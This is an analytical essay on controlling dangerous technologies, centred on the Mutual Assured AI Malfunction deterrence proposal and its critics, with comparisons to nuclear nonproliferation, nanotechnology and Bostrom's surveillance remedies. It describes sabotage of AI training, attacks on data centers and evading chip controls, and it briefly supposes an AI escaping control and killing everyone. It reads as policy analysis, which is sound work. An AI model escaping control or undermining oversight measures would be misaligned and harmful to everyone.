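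This is an argument for tight control by one side. It has some force, since a satisfied country has less to gain from a war. But Russia and China would have to trust the United States to stay satisfied, and they have reasons not to. American officers argued for preventive war in the 1950s, and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026 partly to stop it from getting a bomb. Without that trust, a lead that makes the United States feel safe may provoke a rival to attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

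### How rival AI programs might deter each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to manage that danger. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

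The reasoning starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. A country might build it through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. For example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human, might make a decade of progress in a year. If the country kept control of the AI, it might invent weapons that let it dominate everyone else. If it lost control, the AI might kill everyone. Other countries would be in grave danger either way, so they would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

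They would also have the means. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on the developers
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training of a model so that it turns out badly
- open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
- missile attacks on the data centers
- threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

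Protecting a project against all of this would be very hard. Building a data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage it during construction, and spies and hackers could still get in afterward. A government that understands this should expect to lose any project that frightens its rivals enough, and so should not start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the United States and China are already in this situation, whether or not either has announced such a policy.

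They think governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, to build large data centers far from cities, and to agree not to fortify those centers. The last proposal is modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defense. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect data centers and report only whether a project broke the rules. This might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that has defeated many arms control proposals. They intend the arrangement to last for years, not decades, while governments work out something better.

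MAIM differs fundamentally from nuclear deterrence because it relies on a standing threat to attack a rival before it has done any harm, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The closest nuclear comparison is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. These precedents are not entirely encouraging, since the attacks made what was left of both countries' programs harder to monitor.

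### Deterrence for great powers, denial for everyone else

Threats of sabotage would do little to deter a terrorist group with no large data center, so *Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with strict limits on who can get advanced chips and models. The proposal would treat the best AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that identified each chip and its buyer, inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said, and a chip that crossed a forbidden border could switch itself off.

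Companies would also have to protect their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. Governments would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. For models used over the internet, companies would check the identity of customers who wanted help with dangerous biology.

The limits are deliberately looser for great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that keeping model weights from Chinese or American intelligence agencies would take years and cripple the companies that tried, partly because a large share of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens. So they want security good enough to stop terrorists. Two or more great powers would therefore have advanced AI and remain vulnerable to sabotage by each other, but they would cooperate to keep the technology from everyone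 else.

MAIM follows the Cold War pattern quite closely. It assumes that a standoff requires control over AI to keep it from actors who can't be deterred, but it doesn't require exactly two great powers. However, each additional power would add another program to watch and another government that might sabotage the wrong target.

### Can rivals see a dangerous project?

For MAIM to work, a government must be able to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but they may miss a better algorithm, which may matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by how much it had achieved with comparatively little hardware.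 The work is also spread over many companies, and Arnold counted at least a dozen in the United States alone that were developing the most advanced models. Spying makes matters worse, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its technology.

Arnold worries that a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project, such as a cloud computing service that needs a lot of chips. False alarms could easily be the more common mistake if breakthroughs are rare. For example, if there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and intelligence agencies would notice it 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when nothing was happening, only about a third of their alarms would be right.

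Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM, because frightened governments would spy on each other and might attack on bad evidence. MAIM at least gives them a reason to accept inspections, since a government is less likely to lose a project it can show is harmless.

They are right that the danger exists without MAIM. But the inspections they count on don't yet exist, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the plan for getting them is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win access to a rival's projects, but a government needs that access to know which projects to threaten. It could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be far more dangerous than MAIM is meant to be.

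### Where is the line?

AI progresses gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable, so a government might never reach a moment when attacking seemed justified. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem." In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), they list seven features of nuclear deterrence, such as a clear line and a known attacker, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each one.

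Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks that is too late, because AI improving AI might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could react. An earlier line based on a model's abilities would be hard to draw, since developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and a model that is better at programming in general will also be better at AI research. People can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools. Abecassis would therefore put the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Rivals could see either activity, but a line that early would mean giving up many of AI's benefits.

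Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

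The power grid is a weaker example than it looks, because everyone would know if it had gone down, even if nobody knew exactly how much damage would bring retaliation. With AI research, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. A company whose AI does 70% of its research this year and 80% next year crosses no visible line, and a government that waited for 100% might find out too late. The answer about timing is stronger, but it depends on forecasts of something that has never happened.

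### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to a copy made before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games that Abecassis has observed, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and the projects continued more slowly.

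Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a bombed data center or move the work elsewhere. Michael Mazarr of RAND, who co-wrote an early critique of MAIM, argues in a later essay that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The most advanced ones depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to hide underground. Security at most AI companies is poor. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also think sabotage can be useful even if it only causes delay.

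The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. If the leader would finish in 24 months and its rival in 30, sabotage that delayed the leader by eight months would put the rival ahead. But if both sides were delayed by eight months, the leader would still finish six months earlier. The extra time would be much more useful if governments used it to agree on inspections than if they used it to protect their data centers.

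The threatened sabotage must also hurt a government more than holding back would. Mazarr and his colleagues objected that a government that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would have lost to sabotage, so it might as well try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give payoffs that can make this objection precise. In the view they criticize, two states each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters.

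Suppose that your rival holds back but will try to sabotage you if you race. You get 3 if you don't race and 4 if you race and the sabotage fails. If successful sabotage only returns you to 3, racing is always the better choice because it can't leave you worse off. If it also destroys a huge investment and starts a dangerous confrontation, leaving you with 1, racing is better only when the chance that sabotage works is below one third.

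Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, face steadily harsher attacks, and reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These are real burdens, but they mostly punish the racer rather than stop its project, and Abecassis notes that threats to punish are generally more likely to escalate than threats to block. So MAIM probably has to rely on the most dangerous part of its escalation ladder to deter a country that badly wants to win.

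### Who gains by moving first?

The strongest reason to fear MAIM is that it could encourage each side to strike first, which is also what made vulnerable missiles so dangerous. A government close to a breakthrough would expect an attack and might strike first to protect its project. Its rival, knowing this, would have reason to attack even sooner. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side feels pressure to act before it has good evidence.

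The attacker would also have to consider nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be believable.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that such criticisms hold MAIM to the standards of a different kind of deterrence. They argue that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, so it doesn't need a secure force that can retaliate. It also doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. This is a fair answer about retaliation by the state that carries out the sabotage. But the victim can still retaliate, and if it isn't sure who attacked, it may hit the wrong country.

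The need for MAIM and its stability therefore both depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives AI. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that it will, a country with superintelligence still couldn't completely dominate a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would have less reason to risk a war by attacking data centers. If Pimpale is right that a large lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, the rival would have a much stronger reason to attack, but the leading country would also have more reason to strike first, making MAIM hardest to keep stable where it is most needed.

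### Mutual restraint instead of threats

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and make its society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to destroy it in a surprise attack.

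Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If that is right, neither country would face a single moment when it had to attack or be conquered. Other dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism and AI accidents, would grow in the meantime, and threats to bomb data centers would not reduce most of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before this essay and answered only the earlier critique, but one of their points applies to the essay too. They argue that wary governments won't accept promises of restraint unless they can detect cheating and respond to it. Mazarr agrees that promises alone would not be enough, but hiding data centers to protect them would also make cheating harder to detect.

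The disagreement is largely about how big an advantage AI could give its owner, and how quickly. During the Cold War, protecting missiles made the standoff more stable, while defending cities against missiles threatened to destabilize it. If AI gives only gradual advantages, hardening a data center is like hardening a missile silo, and Mazarr's advice is sound. If AI can produce a decisive advantage within a year, hardening a data center is more like defending cities, because a country could use the data center to prepare to escape retaliation altogether. Its rivals would then want the data center to be vulnerable to attack.

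Nobody knows which view is closer to the truth. Reciprocal inspections and early warnings would help in either case, and both sides of the argument support some version of them. Hardening is more difficult to undo, which is a reason to delay it while the evidence is so poor.

### Can a few groups keep advanced AI to themselves?

AI depends on advanced chips, which are fairly easy to control, and trained models, which are very hard to control. The chips are like enriched uranium because only a few very expensive factories can make them, and a small number of large data centers hold most of the world's supply, measured by computing power. A trained model is more like a cyber weapon. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best freely available models take up about one terabyte,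 which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Controls therefore have to work before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agreement under which governments would ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. If a government broke the rules and later promised to delete the model, nobody could check that it hadn't kept a hidden copy, whereas inspectors can weigh the plutonium a country gives up.

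*The Closing Window* classifies the ways in which governments could lose this option by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Development |
|---|---|
| Possible | States refuse inspections; AI companies block restrictions; enforcement is too weak; someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of chips; more countries make them; developers learn to train models across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
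| Almost impossible | Training becomes far more efficient; a new kind of AI needs much less computing; someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

Efficiency may be the hardest of these to manage. Estimates suggest that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, 100 would be enough in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in less than two at the faster rate. A hundred chips would be much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

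Controls inside AI chips could help for a while. In *Part III* of a series on the subject, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding to each chip a secure processor that could prove how the owner was using the chip, or block forbidden uses. Each chip might carry two such processors, one built by each rival country, so that neither had to trust the other's. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new chips. If they tested one in 1,000, and someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But a thief may need only one altered chip to extract a powerful model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large secret training project than at preventing the theft of a model.

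Companies can also spread AI by publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest models available to the public, and further behind the leading companies' unreleased models.

If a gap of some months persists, a few companies can keep a dangerous ability to themselves for about that long, or longer if the makers of open-weight models decide not to publish. In 2025 Arnold noted that leading Chinese companies were increasingly releasing their models openly. Barnett thinks that if only a small group had a dangerous model's weights, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further. Once thousands of people had downloaded them, it could be impossible to stop people from running the model.

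*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that if the United States guards its AI chips like uranium, it could persuade China to do the same, since neither country gains if terrorists get the chips. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States similarly helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons. But guarding chips would not stop a company from publishing a dangerous model.

A ban on publishing such models would need China's cooperation, which might not come until China and the United States are vulnerable to each other. Hatz describes an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to wait until the superpowers were in that position. The United States and China have no comparable agreement about what a stable balance in AI would be. Other countries may also resent a club that keeps the best technology for its members, as many resented the nuclear treaty.

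### Companies as holders

Private companies build the most advanced AI, so they hold the technology themselves, which nuclear arms makers never did. They have no missiles and no cities to lose, so a foreign government that wants to deter a company has to threaten the country where it operates. The company's own government can regulate it but may be reluctant to. Abecassis suggests that a government might let companies keep developing superintelligence because it fears losing the race if it interferes.

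Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and points out that their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has argued that some regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in its race with China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making developers partly liable if someone uses their AI to cause great harm, for example by building a weapon of mass destruction. A company would then have something to lose by being careless, and regulators would not have to keep up with which safeguards work best. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

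Companies could also agree on limits among themselves, but each would be tempted to win business by being less strict than the others, as nuclear exporters were in the 1950s. Those exporters cooperated only when the superpowers pressured them. AI companies would face no such pressure to keep an agreement unless governments enforced it, and the agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

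## What does tight control cost, and what could replace it?

Restricting a technology to a few holders gives them an advantage over everyone else. Outsiders may put up with this if the danger is serious and they expect a fairer arrangement later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 186 countries have put up with it, many for more than 50 years, without getting a fairer arrangement.

### Holders and outsiders

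In Article VI of the treaty, the five recognized nuclear powers promise to negotiate toward disarmament. *A Broken Bargain*, an analysis of the 2026 review conference by the think tank BASIC, describes that promise as part of a bargain in which other countries gave up the bomb.

According to *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), a critique of the organizations that promote nonproliferation, countries without the bomb soon complained that the nuclear powers were not keeping their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1980 the dispute stopped a review conference from adopting a final declaration. The non-nuclear countries had their best chance to press the nuclear powers in 1995, when the treaty's original term ran out and they could have threatened to let it lapse or renewed it for a limited period. Instead, the members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear countries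 lost that leverage. Not long after President Obama called in Prague for a world without nuclear weapons, he agreed to an $85 billion modernization of the American arsenal.

The first draft of a final document for the 2026 conference included the principle that extending the treaty forever did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons forever. The last draft omitted this principle, as well as references to a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt in producing bomb material, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their promises while neglecting their own. Seventy-five countries have joined a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed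 states boycotted its first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The complaint is mostly fair. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads at the Cold War peak to about 12,000 now, so *The Nonproliferation Complex* goes too far in claiming that no nuclear power has moved even nominally toward disarmament. But most of that reduction happened decades ago, and several arsenals are growing again. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* points out that the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time since 1972, and concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

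The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had led nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended the inequality in 1986. He thought it could be acceptable if the holders kept the weapons only for self-defense, took special care to avoid using them, preserved the independence of other states, and came to rely on the weapons less. He thought the alternatives he considered, wider ownership and total disarmament, were more likely to lead to nuclear war. Even if he was right about that, his defense depends on how the holders behave, and they are doing badly at reducing their reliance on the weapons.

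So far, resentment has not led many countries to build a bomb. *The Nonproliferation Complex* accepts that countries that feel safe have little reason to act on their resentment. That could change if a country like South Korea stopped trusting its protector, because the nuclear powers would then be appealing to a rule they had ignored themselves. Governments can also use the rule to justify attacks like those on Iraq and Iran, since a civilian nuclear program nearly always gives them something to suspect.

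### What everyone else goes without

A weapon's key technology may also have peaceful uses. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, discussed one such technology, molecular manufacturing, in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002). He imagined a tabletop factory that could copy itself in about an hour from less than a dollar's worth of methanol. Anyone who had one could make tools or medical equipment for almost nothing. He thought that an uncontrolled factory would be too dangerous, but that total control would leave vast numbers of people in needless poverty.

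*Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*, from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposes a compromise in which many people could have factories that make only a restricted range of products. The restrictions would have to be very good, because an approved product that could itself manufacture anything would give its owner an unrestricted factory. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would sell DNA to researchers, but nobody could simply buy a machine for making it. Researchers might have to wait longer for DNA and pay more for it.

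Some restrictions sacrifice very little. Bostrom thinks the benefit of enriching uranium with lasers, slightly cheaper nuclear power, could hardly outweigh the danger. Other restrictions could lead to many deaths. If a restriction blocked a medical technology that would have saved 100,000 people a year, it would have to lower the annual risk of a catastrophe that killed 100 million by 0.1 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost.

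Governments may also impose tight controls to guard against a technology that never arrives. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) wrote that molecular manufacturing would almost certainly exist by 2020, and it still does not. Even so, he did not want a crackdown, because he feared that strict controls would create a black market in small, easily smuggled factories and that governments would respond with constant surveillance. Phoenix expected that the police would need power to use force against random people and their property, so he thought it crucial that they be incorruptible, which no police force has ever been.

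### How few is too few?

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology feared the unrestricted spread of this technology, but it also opposed a monopoly by one nation, bloc or company. Treder (2006) added in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* that the benefits should be shared as widely as possible. Treder and Phoenix listed both global war and worldwide oppressive government among the dangers.

Phoenix wanted several organizations because they would be good at different things. Security forces have to keep secrets and use force. Companies have to compete for customers, and people who give designs away have to publish them. He thought any one of these groups would try to apply its methods to everything if it ran the whole system. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called for a special administrative system for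 the technology and argued that the system would take time to create.

A monopoly is also dangerous because the holder's government can change. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of being under an abusive government at any given time.

| Holders | Chance that at least one is abusive | Chance that all are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
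| 9 | 61% | one in a billion |

Adding holders makes it more likely that somebody dangerous has the weapon, but less likely that he has no rival. By this reasoning, going from one holder to two or three provides most of the protection against tyranny. Each holder after that adds to the risk of war and accidents but adds little to that protection.

But rivals don't always check one another. The five recognized nuclear powers are on bad terms, yet they worked together in New York to protect their shared privileges. Two or three holders could agree to leave each other alone while each oppressed its own people or neighbors. Outsiders therefore need some power, such as a say in how inspectors work or the right to end the arrangement if the holders break their promises.

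### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom argues that only two measures could protect the world against dangerous inventions in general. One is preventive policing that could stop almost anyone who begins preparing a mass attack, including people whom no punishment would deter. The other is global governance that could reliably make states cooperate even when their vital interests give them strong reasons not to.

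Policing could deal with "easy nukes," where the danger comes from individuals. It would not help if two governments each had a strong reason to strike first, and someone would have to disarm both and keep inspecting them. A disease that one person could use to kill billions would call for both remedies, because one country that refused to watch its citizens would put every other country at risk.

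Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person each year, watching the whole world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

Errors might be a bigger problem than money. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use a homemade nuclear bomb. If the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, the police would detain 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept that ratio after losing a few great cities. It would be much harder to accept before any attack. And a system that missed one plotter in a thousand would still leave eight free, which matters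 a great deal if one successful attack could kill billions.

Bostrom says that certain inventions would make both remedies necessary, but he does not say that the world should adopt either one. He also says that the remedies could help despots stay in power and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would be a "single point of failure," because if fanatics captured it, no independent country would be left to try anything better. If the chance of capture were 0.1% each year, the risk over a century would be about 10%, which might be no lower than the risk of war that the government was meant to remove.

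A surveillance system might take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, which he admits would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism." Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce that risk, but would help less against a government that could take over all of them.

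*The Nonproliferation Complex* also ends by favoring world government, arguing that independent states will eventually fight a great war and that deterrence can only postpone it. But independence does not make a great war inevitable, because the total risk can stay limited if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough. A world government could also have a civil war over who controlled its weapons.

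Bostrom calls for less than a world state. In his view, an institution that could settle only the few disputes capable of destroying civilization would be enough. For this purpose alone, he adds, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would also be enough. Treder and Phoenix wanted to prevent that kind of monopoly.

### Defenses that make attack pointless

If no attack could succeed, it would matter much less who had the weapon. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes that rival powers eventually use AI to design and mass-produce defensive weapons, built so that each side can check that the other's really are defensive. They could keep competing for now and switch to this plan later, when AI had made production far cheaper.

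Drexler expects secure software first, then better ways of verifying agreements, then enormous productive capacity, and large-scale defenses last. This order is dangerous because, for a time, each side would have factories able to produce a vast army but no adequate defense against the other's. A half-finished defense could also make a first strike more tempting.

A defense that stopped 99% of incoming warheads would let through ten out of 1,000, but only one out of 100, so it would be much more useful after deep cuts in offensive weapons. Defense therefore still needs limits on those weapons during the transition, and perhaps afterward, to keep attackers from building more. Vaccines and air filters are easier to introduce than missile defenses because they don't help anyone disarm a rival.

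### Mutual transparency

Drexler also wants rivals to use what he calls structured transparency, in which each side proves it is keeping to a limit without revealing much else. Like the automated data-center inspectors described earlier, this could expose cheating while revealing fewer military secrets.

He argues that rivals have a reason to cooperate because none of them can be confident of winning an AI race. They don't know what the next AI systems will be able to do, or what the others have secretly built or stolen. In 2023 the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. A government that became sure it was losing might do something desperate, possibly with nuclear weapons.

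But if uncertainty restrains both sides, inspections could remove some of that restraint by revealing that one side was far ahead or that the other's weapons were easy to destroy. Drexler answers that rivals can choose to reveal only what reassures. That may be possible for warhead counts, but it is harder for AI. He also expects better algorithms to keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs, so computing power might be the wrong thing for inspectors to count.

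Transparency can't replace control, since it only shows whether the parties are obeying limits. It also does nothing about a group that has agreed to no limits and admits no inspectors. But it could make control fairer if outsiders could inspect the groups that hold the technology as closely as those groups inspect them.

### Negotiated disarmament

Abolishing nuclear weapons would end the division between countries that have them and countries that don't, but *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) argues that supporters of abolition often ignore why countries want the weapons. For abolition to happen, Pakistan would have to believe that India would not attack it with a larger conventional army. Estonia would have to trust an alliance without nuclear weapons to protect it from Russia. Many Russians would have to stop believing that the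 United States wants to replace their government. Neither Pakistan nor Russia can be forced to disarm, and their leaders expect that disarming unilaterally would destroy them politically.

For now, Perkovich and colleagues recommend making the competition safer. Nuclear powers would accept that they can't avoid being vulnerable to one another, give up plans to destroy each other's forces first where those plans would provoke a dangerous response, and limit missile defenses for the same reason. They would also end "overkill," meaning arsenals so destructive that using them would do more harm than the attack they are meant to prevent. Perkovich and colleagues cite an estimate that even a small nuclear war, with 18 fairly low-yield weapons used mainly on military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within a few weeks.

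They admit that much of this has little political hope today. They cite the 1980s as a precedent, when arms control seemed just as hopeless, yet within a decade the superpowers had eliminated or withdrawn whole categories of nuclear weapons. However, fewer governments had to agree then.

Complete disarmament faces another problem, which *The Nonproliferation Complex* considers insurmountable. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter when every country has thousands, but they could let their owner threaten anyone if no other country had any. Each of the last countries with warheads would therefore worry that another was cheating, and even countries that had disarmed long before could build new bombs quickly. Inspectors have already lost track of enough Iranian uranium for about a dozen bombs.

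Disarmament would therefore need permanently stricter control of nuclear material than the world has now. But the same rules would apply to everyone, so the outsiders would have less to resent.

### Resilience

Resilience means limiting the damage when an attack gets through. Bostrom recommends better monitoring of outbreaks, stronger public health systems and improved air filters. Computer backups and food reserves serve the same purpose. These measures work even if nobody knows who the attacker was, and many would also help in a natural disaster.

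How much resilience would reduce the risk depends on how many attacks it takes to cause a catastrophe. In an earlier example based on Bostrom's reasoning, that number was equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to 100,000, and 8,000 dangerous people had a 78% chance of being enough. If resilience raised the number needed tenfold, the chance would fall to 58%. Keeping the weapon from nine people in ten would lower the chance by the same amount, but resilience would do so without restricting anyone.

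Resilience helps least against the worst weapons. Backups can restore a computer network, but a city can't get back the people it loses, and a disease that spreads fast enough could overwhelm any health system. Shelters for a whole population might also alarm a rival, who could think the country was preparing to start a war and survive the retaliation.

Resilience and control work better together. In the same example, limiting the weapon to one person in a thousand would leave eight dangerous people and an 18% risk. If it then took at least ten dangerous people to cause a catastrophe, those eight could not cause one. A more resilient society could also have looser controls, because it could survive a few failures.

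### Permanent control or control that buys time

All four alternatives take time, and tight control can provide some of it. Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first or soon after the danger. This would not be enough if no good defense against a weapon ever becomes possible.

Suppose that tight control keeps the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.2%. If nothing better replaces it, the total risk over a century is about 18%. If it lasts 20 years and something better then cuts the annual risk to 0.02%, the total is about 5%. But if control fails after 20 years and nothing is ready to replace it, it has only postponed the danger. Control is most useful when the alternatives are improving faster than the control is weakening. That may be hard to achieve with AI, since limits on computing power become less effective every year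 and Drexler expects the best defenses to come last.

Permanent control is easier to justify when it applies to everyone. A treaty could permanently require every country to account for its plutonium without permanently allowing a few countries to make bombs from it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two, and in 1995 its members made both permanent without setting a date for disarmament.

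Countries that accept limits on a new technology could ask for an expiry date and refuse to extend the limits unless the holders had kept their promises. But the limits might then expire before anything was ready to replace them.
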